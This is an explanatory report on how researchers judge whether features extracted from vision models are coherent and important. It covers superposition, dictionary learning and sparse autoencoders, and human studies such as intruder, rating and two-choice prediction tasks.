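# Evaluating the coherence and importance of learned features in vision models

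## What a learned feature is, and the two questions asked of it

Vision models are neural networks that take an image as input and output, for example, the name of the main object or a numerical summary that other software can use. Training adjusts millions of internal weights until the outputs on example images are correct, but people still don't know which visual patterns the finished model depends on. Interpretability researchers try to find out by extracting features, which are candidate patterns, such as stripes, snouts or wheels, that the network appears to detect internally. Current methods extract thousands of features from a single layer of a model.

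A feature helps to explain a model only if it is both coherent and important. Coherence is the degree to which the images that activate the feature share one pattern that people can recognise. Importance is the degree to which the model's output depends on the feature. A feature can have either property without the other because of how researchers obtain features.

### From an image to a direction

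A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each activation.

The two main kinds of vision model arrange these numbers differently. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where its pattern occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes one vector for each. Patches 16 pixels wide give 196 vectors, and patches 14 pixels wide give 256. When an analysis needs a single vector for the whole image, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026)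 uses either the class token, a summary vector that some transformers compute alongside the patch vectors, or the average of the patch vectors. Features of patch vectors are easier to locate in the image, while features of the summary vector are usually closer to the model's prediction.

A unit is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.8 times one unit plus 0.6 times another. An image's activation of a direction is the sum of each unit's activation times its weight. A single unit is therefore a direction with one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions. Here, "feature" always means a direction, whether a single unit or a learned combination, that researchers treat as one thing to interpret.

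The definition deliberately omits human understanding. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand, but hesitated because a model might learn a real regularity that nobody yet has a concept for. If features were understandable by definition, testing them for coherence would tell us nothing new.

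### Superposition

Single units are the obvious place to look for features, and some respond to a single kind of pattern. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves at one particular orientation. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. Unit 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share but found none. Instead, images optimised to excite the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets.

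The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each of many features its own direction, but some of these directions overlap slightly, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most images), because features with overlapping directions then rarely occur together.

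Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. It registers at −0.81 on the other two directions, but the network's ReLU function replaces negative values with zero.

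Polysemantic units follow from the geometry. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so each unit must take part in several features and responds whenever any of them is present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, as a further consequence, rare features are the most likely to share units this way.

How far this applies to full-sized models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what to generalise from networks with a few units and synthetic data. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They extracted directions from two convolutional classifiers and scored how concentrated each direction was on a single unit, from 0 (spread evenly over all units) to 1 (one unit only). The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. Most directions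 therefore involve many units, as superposition predicts, although an extraction method that blended separate patterns would also produce low scores.

### Dictionary learning

If features do not line up with units, researchers have to search for their directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main search methods all solve one problem, known as dictionary learning. Take *n* images and a layer with *p* units, and put the activations in a matrix A with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Then look for two matrices such that

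A ≈ UVᵀ

V has *k* columns, and each column is one direction in activation space. Together these columns are the dictionary. U has a row for each image, and the entries in that row state how much of each feature the image contains. The activations of an image are thus approximately a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with the weights in U. All the methods minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, and they differ in what they require of the two matrices:

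- k-means: each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every image gets exactly one feature.
- Principal components: the columns of V have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): no entry of U or V is negative, so features add up and never cancel.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE): a small neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries in each row.

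Because of these requirements, k-means cannot find both a wheel and a window in the same image. Principal components reconstruct the activations best, with a relative error on ResNet50 that Fel and colleagues measured at 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But their directions shifted far more than those from the other two methods when the researchers repeated the extraction on other subsets of the images. Principal components can also miss a dog's head if every picture of a dog has one, because the method captures what varies between images. NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative.

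An SAE's encoder computes z = σ(W(a − b) + c) from an activation vector a, where W, b and c are learned and σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder reconstructs a as Vz + b, so z corresponds to a row of U. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation vector has entries. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 7,680 features on vectors of 768 entries and allowed 38 features to be active for each patch.

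Neither the formula nor the constraints refer to meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large dictionary, sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions are at most necessary conditions for features people can understand. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) add in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in an SAE's size or starting values can produce a quite different dictionary. Low reconstruction error is therefore no reason to prefer one of these dictionaries to another as an explanation.

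### The materials evaluators work with

A direction is a list of hundreds of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading, so evaluators turn it into pictures. Most often they run a dataset through the model and keep the images that activate the feature most strongly, called the top-activating images. A heatmap laid over each image marks the regions where the feature responds. Evaluators can also synthesise a visualisation with an optimiser, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the feature's activation (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues gave participants one synthesised image together with nine top-activating photographs and their heatmaps.

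Synthesised images and photographs support different conclusions about a feature. Everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the feature's activation, so Olah and colleagues treat such images as causal evidence. Photographs show which inputs activate the feature in practice, and may reveal an unrelated pattern that also activates it but that the optimiser never found.

Photographs alone cannot show which of two properties a feature responds to if those properties always occur together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two SAE features with nearly identical top-activating images and regions. A difference appeared only when the researchers turned each feature up and down and decoded the altered activations into pictures. One feature tracked whether a pattern was present, and the other tracked how dense it was.

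They then had a language model guess which of two similar new images activated a feature more, a task where random guessing is right half the time. For DINOv3, a vision transformer, on photographs of North American birds, the language model was right 66.3 per cent of the time with top-activating images alone and 68.2 per cent with the altered pictures added. Adding images that barely activate the feature, instead of the altered pictures, raised accuracy to 73.0 per cent. On ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday object photographs, adding the altered pictures to the top-activating images reduced accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. Images that barely activate a feature therefore seem to help more dependably than altered pictures.

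### Three requirements

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) set out the conditions a feature should meet before anyone uses it in an explanation. They wrote about "concepts", which in their method (ACE) are groups of similar image segments.

A concept is *meaningful* if each example of it means something on its own, as a patch of texture does and a single pixel may not, and different people attach similar meanings to the example. It is *coherent* if its examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. It is *important* if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class. The researchers offered this list as a starting point and did not claim it was complete.

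Meaningfulness and coherency both concern what people recognise, and most later studies test them together. This report uses "coherence" to cover both. Importance concerns the model, and common sense is a poor guide to it. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object in question is necessary and the background colour is not. But when they analysed Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

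### Important for what?

"Importance" is ambiguous in dictionary learning, because a feature can matter a lot for reconstructing a layer's activations and hardly at all for the model's output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. A "grass" feature may be needed to reconstruct the activations, since much of the picture is grass, but the network would recognise the dog without it.

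The arithmetic is simplest in the last layer before the output, where the logit of a class (the score that the classifier later converts into a probability) is a weighted sum of the activations, a·w + b, where w holds the weights for that class. If the activations are a sum of features, each with strength *u* and direction *v*, then each feature contributes *u* × (*v*·w) to the logit. In an invented example, grass has strength 5 and fur has strength 2, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Leaving out grass adds 25 to the squared reconstruction error, and leaving out fur adds only 4. But if *v*·w for the class "St Bernard" is 0.1 for grass and 3 for fur, then grass contributes 0.5 to the logit and fur contributes 6.

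Dictionary learning involves only the strengths and directions, not the class weights. Researchers therefore have to measure a feature's importance for the output separately, and for a stated class, since the same grass feature might matter much more for another class. Features in earlier layers don't contribute to the output through a simple sum, so researchers have to estimate their effect by removing them or by other means.

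### Four combinations

Because the two properties are independent in principle, a feature can fall into any of four groups.

| Feature | Example | What goes wrong if the analyst checks one property |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and important | The police logo, for the class "police van" (Ghorbani and colleagues) | With coherence alone, the analyst cannot tell it from the asphalt below; with importance alone, the analyst cannot say what the model detects |
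| Coherent, not important | The asphalt under the van (Ghorbani and colleagues) | Having checked coherence, the analyst reports that the model recognises vans by the road |
| Important, not coherent | A unit like 4e:55, supposing that its removal lowers the scores of both cats and cars | Having checked importance, the analyst names it after the first few images, calls it a cat detector and overlooks the cars |
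| Neither | An SAE feature that almost never activates | Having found it incoherent, the analyst spends time deciphering it as if the model used it |

Features can be interpretable, influential, both or neither, and none of these groups is rare. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For interpretability, they measured how well each feature's activations fitted a label from a fixed list. For influence, which they call steerability, they forced the feature to a set value while the model processed a blank white image, had a connected language model name the image's content in one word, and compared that word with the label. They counted scores above each measure's average as high. By that standard, 18.84 per cent of features were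 high on both measures, 19.87 per cent only on interpretability, and 25.03 per cent only on steerability. The remaining 36.26 per cent, largely inactive, were low on both.

By these shares, 49 per cent of the more interpretable features were also steerable, against 41 per cent of the rest, so the label score only weakly predicted influence. The shares depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. The steerability score also counts an effect only when it agrees with the label, so a powerful feature with a wrong label would score low. Forcing a feature on in a blank image is a different test from removing it from a photograph, and removal is closer to what importance means here.

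## Asking people whether a feature's examples belong together

The simplest way to test coherence is to show people a feature's examples and see whether they find a shared pattern. Participants pick out an image that does not belong, name what the images have in common, or rate how clear the common pattern is. They see the examples but not the model's output, so their answers help evaluate the feature's coherence but not its importance.

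### Intruders, names and ratings

In an intruder task, the participant sees several examples of one feature and one image from elsewhere, in random order, and has to find the odd one out. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the task in 2009 to test topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. They showed participants a topic's five most probable words and a sixth word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. People easily spot "violin" among the names of five farm animals, but they can only guess if the topic's words are unrelated.

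The number of images sets the chance level. Someone who guesses among *n* images is right in 1/*n* of the questions, which is 16.7 per cent for six images and 20 per cent for five. If a participant sees the pattern in a share *s* of the questions and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

An accuracy of 60 per cent with five images therefore means the participant saw the pattern in half of the questions. The true share may be lower, because people who can rule out one or two images guess among fewer than *n* images.

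Difficulty depends mostly on the intruder. If a feature's examples are car wheels, a patch of sky stands out by its colour alone, and a participant could reject it without noticing the wheels. A headlight from the same cars is harder to reject because its colour and setting don't distinguish it from the wheels. A bicycle wheel may be impossible to reject, and if it activates the feature too, the question has no right answer. Researchers can prevent this by checking that the feature barely responds to the intruder, much as Chang and colleagues required the intruder word to be improbable in the topic.

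In a naming task, participants describe the shared pattern in their own words, and the score is usually the share who give the most common answer. Nobody can calculate a chance level for this score, because it depends on which words come to mind. If all the examples come from photographs of dogs, most people may answer "dog" even if the examples share nothing more specific. A fair baseline would be the score for random segments from the same photographs. The score also depends on which words the researchers count as synonyms.

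Ratings have no right answer, so an average rating is hard to interpret alone. On a scale from 1 to 4, a person who picked numbers at random would average 2.5, but a careful person who saw no pattern would give 1 every time. Researchers therefore need to compare a feature's ratings with ratings of something else, such as single units or random sets of images, without telling the raters which is which.

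### The ACE study

ACE, the method that Ghorbani and colleagues tested on Inception-V3, was an early attempt to find concepts without asking anyone to label examples first. It works on one class at a time, in four steps:

1. Segment. A fast algorithm cuts each of 50 images of the class into regions at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. The levels are meant to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. A class yields up to 7,250 segments.
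2. Cluster. ACE stretches each segment to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions, and records the activations it produces in a late layer. It then uses k-means to group segments whose activations lie close together.
3. Remove outliers. ACE discards segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms a cluster, while grass that appears in only one picture does not.
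4. Score. For each cluster, ACE shifts the activations of the class's images slightly towards the cluster's direction and counts the share of images whose class score rises. This share is known as the TCAV score.

The first three steps are meant to produce coherent groups, and the last estimates importance. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the quality of the result is limited by the segmentation, the clustering and, above all, the network's measure of similarity. A network might place two segments close together even if they look unrelated to a person, so the groups had to be tested with people.

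About 30 people answered intruder questions, in which they looked for the odd one out among six images. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. The researchers discarded four more as practice. On average, participants got 14.9 of 15 right (99 per cent) for ACE's concepts and 14.6 of 15 (97 per cent) for the hand-labelled ones.

In a second experiment, 30 people saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, about 56 per cent used the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and the two most frequent words covered 77 per cent of the answers. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These people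 probably saw the same thing and differed only over how specific to be, so the share of people who agree on a word can understate how coherent a concept is.

The intruder scores are too high for these fifteen concepts to be random collections of segments. But they cannot show that ACE finds more coherent concepts than human labellers, since both scores are almost perfect and differ by only 0.3 of a question. ACE was also only 0.1 of a question short of a perfect score, so these questions were too easy to reveal the advantage of a better method, even one that may do much better than ACE on harder questions.

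*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) later compared methods on a different task, predicting a classifier's decisions. Participants trained with explanations of the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new images. Each group's accuracy was divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. For a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, ACE scored 1.15. CRAFT, the paper's own method, scored 1.38 when participants saw only its concepts, as with ACE, and 1.53 when they also saw heatmaps locating the concepts in each image. For a classifier of two kinds of fox, both methods scored below 1 (0.78 for ACE and 0.87 for CRAFT with heatmaps). Concepts that people recognise at a glance may therefore do little to help them predict what the model will do.

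### Intruders from the same class

CRAFT extracts concepts by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of image crops. Concepts that are separate in an earlier layer may merge in a later one, because the network gradually makes the activations of all images in a class more similar. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts by taking the 10 per cent of crops that activate it most and repeating the factorisation on their activations in an earlier layer.

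To test whether splitting helps, the researchers recruited 36 experts in machine learning and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision, all unpaid volunteers. Each intruder question showed five crops from a single class, four from one concept and one, the intruder, from another. For the class "parachute", for instance, all five crops would come from pictures of parachutes, so participants could not identify the intruder by its class.

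Experts found the intruder in 70.19 per cent of questions about concepts and 74.81 per cent of questions about sub-concepts. Non-experts found it in 61.08 and 67.03 per cent. The improvement from splitting concepts into sub-concepts was statistically significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). In both groups it was smaller than the gap between experts and non-experts on concepts, which was about 9 percentage points. A gap of that size between two studies might therefore reflect only who took part.

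Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fit better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1 per cent of the time and non-experts 74.95 per cent. This shows that the sub-concepts follow similarities people can see, though a narrower group has an advantage in any comparison like this. A group of near-identical photographs would pass every test of coherence but reveal very little about what the model has learned.

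*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test on another kind of feature. The method finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most and ranks them by their effect on the output. Some of these directions were polysemantic. The direction for "police van" responded to tyres and police lettering but also to dogs' chests, and another responded to babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The method therefore clusters the images that activate each direction most and gives each cluster its own direction.

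The 30 participants answered ten intruder questions, each with four examples of one concept and one of a different concept. The examples were ImageNet photographs masked to show only the regions where the concept was most active. Accuracy averaged 88 per cent, which fell between the results for ACE and CRAFT.

| Study and material | Images per question | Correct (%) | Pattern seen, allowing for guesses (%) |
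|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE concepts | 6 | 99 | 99 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, hand-labelled concepts | 6 | 97 | 96 |
| Graziani and colleagues, refined directions | 5 | 88 | 85 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues, concepts, experts | 5 | 70 | 63 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues, concepts, non-experts | 5 | 61 | 51 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues, sub-concepts, experts | 5 | 75 | 69 |
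| Fel, Picard and colleagues, sub-concepts, non-experts | 5 | 67 | 59 |

The last column applies the formula given earlier. The formula corrects for the number of images but not for how the intruders were chosen, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods. CRAFT's concepts may be as coherent as ACE's and have lower scores only because their intruders came from the same class. To compare the methods, researchers would have to test the same people on all of them and choose every intruder by the same rule.

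### Rating features on a scale

Ratings suit large numbers of features because nobody has to select an intruder for each one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares ratings of SAE features and single units in every layer of a vision transformer. The researchers randomly sampled 640 visualisations per layer from the SAE features and units. They rated each one as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not (0), with a short explanation, without knowing whether it showed an SAE feature or a unit. Because specialists' expectations might bias their ratings, 16 people from outside the field also took part. Both groups rated the SAE features as clearly more interpretable than the units in every layer.

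Features in the middle layers scored lower than those in early and late layers. Some middle-layer features seemed to represent patterns that are hard to notice, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A low rating can therefore mean that the examples have nothing in common or that the raters missed the pattern.

How researchers display a feature also affects its rating. Many early-layer features look meaningless in whole images but make sense once the viewer sees the single patch that activates them most. For example, one first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners only when they fall neatly inside one patch, which a viewer would be unlikely to work out from the full photographs.

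Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the effect of the display directly. They took 100 random features from an SAE variant trained on a convolutional version of DINOv3 and used three methods to produce images for each feature. MACO adjusts an image until it activates the feature strongly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, uses the feature's activation to steer an image generator without a prompt. The researchers tuned the three methods so that the images from each activated the features about equally.

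Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images without knowing which method had produced each set. A score of 1 meant the rater could not really see a shared concept, and a 4 meant the concept was very clear and supported by informative images.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
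| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but the size of its lead depends on which raters are included. Person 3 gave almost every MACO set the lowest possible score, while Person 1 found MACO nearly as clear as EnergyDPS. Averaged over the four people, EnergyDPS leads MACO by 0.86 points, but without Person 3 the lead falls to 0.30. The order of the other two methods, MACO and DiffExplainer, is also uncertain. The paper's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the individual scores in the table average 2.02 and 1.79, which reverses the order.

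The study compares ways of visualising features, not the features themselves. Each column of the table covers the same 100 features, and Person 3's average rose from 1.02 to 3.57 when only the pictures changed. We therefore can't conclude from the MACO column that the features are incoherent, or from the EnergyDPS column that most of them are coherent. The scale rewards informative pictures as well as a clear concept, which favours methods that generate natural-looking images.

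Zhou and colleagues compared SAE features with single units, using EnergyDPS to visualise 100 of each, but GPT-5.4 was the only rater. It gave the features an average score of 2.90 and the units 2.24, and it scored 74 per cent of the features above 2.5, compared with 28 per cent of the units. This agrees with what people reported in the vision transformer study. However, human raters in the main experiment differed from one another by more than a point, so scores from a single rater, human or AI, are weak evidence of how clear a feature is to people in general.

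### How many features, and which ones

Adding participants makes a result more reliable for the features tested but gives no information about the others. ACE's intruder questions covered fifteen concepts. If a researcher drew fifteen concepts at random from everything a method had found, and all fifteen proved coherent, as many as 18 per cent of the method's concepts could still be incoherent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 coherent concepts out of 100 drawn, the figure would be 3 per cent. These limits depend on the number of concepts tested, so recruiting 300 participants instead of 30 would not change them.

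The calculation assumes that features are drawn at random, but many studies select them in other ways. Graziani and colleagues, for example, work with the directions that rank highest for each class. If a researcher tests only the most important features, or the ones that look clearest, the result describes only those features. In an SAE, they can differ greatly from the rest, as the many inactive features in Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE suggest. The vision transformer study drew its features at random, so its average is a better guide to what an analyst will find in a layer.

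Some human studies are designed to validate an automated score rather than to describe a set of features. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked online workers 1,000 questions about image similarity to check its MonoSemanticity score.

### Agreement on the wrong name

People can agree on a name that does not describe what activates the feature. Graziani and colleagues found that the images activating their direction for the class "zebra" included a restaurant menu with black and white stripes. Participants who saw only the zebras would all answer "zebra", even though "stripes" is the better name. ACE is especially prone to this error because it takes all of a concept's examples from one class, so a striped menu could never appear among the zebra segments.

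Polysemantic features can go undetected in the same way. For example, the cat-and-car unit 4e:55 would pass an intruder test if its strongest examples all showed cats.

The form of the question also affects how much agreement researchers find. Graziani and colleagues asked participants whether they accepted names that others had given, and more than 91 per cent did so for every question. In the ACE study, participants had to name the concepts themselves, and agreement was about 56 per cent. The two studies used different concepts, but accepting a name is easier than coming up with it, since someone who would have written "face" can still accept "person". Graziani and colleagues' participants were still less willing to accept the names of concepts from dog breeds, because they disagreed about which animal the masks showed.

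One way to check a feature's name is to have people use it to predict the feature's activations. Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people describe two SAE features and then predict, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly each would respond to new images. Most people recognised "branches" in one feature and "water" in the other, but their predictions were much less uniform. The correlation between a person's predictions and the feature's real activations averaged 0.51 for branches (standard deviation 0.15 between people) and 0.63 for water (standard deviation 0.31).

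Six of the 20 new images did not activate the feature, and only 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions in the naming task. The short names most people agreed on were apparently too broad to separate images that activate the feature from images that do not. With two features and 16 people, this result is only suggestive. But a score for naming agreement would have missed the difference, because it counts a vague name and a precise one as the same answer.

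## Asking people to choose which image activates a feature

An intruder task tests whether a feature's examples look alike. A more demanding task tests whether people can use the examples to predict how the feature will respond to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) reduced this prediction to a choice between two photographs. Later researchers used the same task to compare whole models and to compare single units with learned directions.

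### The two-choice task

Each question concerns one unit and takes four steps:

1. Rank. The researchers run the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set through the network. They average the unit's activation over all positions in each photograph and sort the photographs by the result.
2. Show references. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
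3. Show queries. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. Choose. The participant picks the query that belongs with the strongly activating references and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3. The screen then reveals the right answer.

Participants don't need to know what a unit is. The researchers told non-specialists that a computer program had favourite images and asked them which query image would be another favourite.

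Someone who guesses between two images is right half the time. By the formula for intruder tasks, the share of questions in which the participant saw the pattern is then twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 80 per cent therefore corresponds to seeing the pattern in 60 per cent of questions.

Borowski and colleagues chose queries with extreme activations to estimate the most that people could learn from the references. The strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 images, and the weakly activating one was among the lowest 20. A high score therefore does not mean that people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

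### Photographs against synthesised images

The task was originally meant to test synthesised visualisations, which many researchers considered the best way to show what a unit detects. The references were synthesised images in one condition and photographs in another. The queries were always photographs.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units of InceptionV1. They were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthesised images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, the accuracy gap was wider, with 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthesised images.

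The advantage of photographs did not seem to depend on who took part or on which units the researchers chose. Experts and non-experts in the second experiment did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although with only 10 experts and 13 others, a difference of a few points could have gone undetected. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports an online repeat of the laboratory comparison with 260 people, in which accuracy was again higher with photographs (84 per cent) than with synthesised images (65 per cent).

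One objection is that the task favours photographs, because the queries are also photographs that activate the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that the test should use natural images because people want explanations of how a network responds to them. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting responses to other photographs, but synthesised images may still be better at isolating the cause of a response, which was the main argument for using them.

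### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the causal claim directly. If people know what causes a unit to respond, they should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when that part of the image is covered. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a plain square covering about 16 per cent of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and were asked to choose the version that activated the unit more.

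The study covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 participants for each type of reference. Participants chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without references and 66 to 68 per cent of the time with them, whether the references were synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The improvement was statistically significant, but the differences between types of reference were not, even though the task should have suited synthesised images best.

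Participants could beat chance without references because a unit's response often depends on the most conspicuous part of a photograph. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63 per cent accuracy, as did always choosing the version whose square covered the more uniform region, such as blue sky. Participants with references scored only a few points higher than these rules. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced the MACO visualisation method, reports a similar study with 191 participants. It also notes that the square often fell on the background, which made the question trivial.

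The low scores may reflect limits of the task rather than people misunderstanding the units. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the pattern that matters, and in some questions the two versions activated the unit almost equally. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference in activation grew. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

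### Nine models and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task to test whether larger models have more understandable units. One might expect this because a model with more units has less need to store several features in each, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

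The researchers chose nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people answered questions about each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

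With photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80 per cent. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs scored slightly lower. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of at least 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven models tested with both.

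This result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers single units, which are a poor basis for judging a model because of superposition, and it leaves out DINOv2 and DINOv3, which more recent comparisons include. The researchers' test of harder questions is more widely relevant because it shows how much a score depends on the choice of queries.

For two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP's method, they replaced the most extreme queries with images from the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low percentile. The references stayed the same. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthesised images fell close to chance. With photographs, accuracy fell further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

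An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, but the training set contains about 1.28 million images, so nearly 13,000 of them activate the unit more. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the very strongest examples and little about the rest. The units that were easiest for people with extreme queries were not reliably the easiest with harder ones, so a ranking of units by the standard task may not hold for the images a model usually receives.

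Harder questions would be unfair if strong and moderate activations came from separate groups of images, because the reference images would then show the wrong group. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth peak for each. This makes separate groups less likely, but a polysemantic unit could produce the same plot if unrelated patterns activated it over the same range.

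### Succeeding by elimination

People can also answer correctly without understanding what activates a unit. Suppose the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the queries. A participant can infer that the unit does not detect corn and choose the other query, even with no idea what the strongly activating images have in common.

The first study showed signs of this. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the weakly activating references had been important to their decisions, and the researchers wrote that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image. Participants can't use this shortcut in the occlusion task, because both queries are versions of the same photograph and there are no weakly activating references.

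To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the questions from the nine-model study for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what activates the unit. If people relied on the strongly activating references, their accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent.

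When participants saw only the weakly activating references, accuracy fell to 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 51.3 to 55.9). Both results are significantly above chance, so people can answer some questions by using these references to eliminate the wrong image, and this advantage is larger for ResNet-50. Elimination does not explain most of the original scores, which were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. However, the gap between the models was larger with only the weakly activating references (6.4 points) than in the original scores (3 points).

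### Is subtraction the right correction?

Colin and colleagues corrected for elimination by subtracting each model's baseline from its original score. This leaves ResNet-50 with 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points and ViT-B/32 with 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points (the paper reports 27, presumably because of rounding). The correction moves ViT-B/32 from 3 points behind ResNet-50 to 3.4 points ahead.

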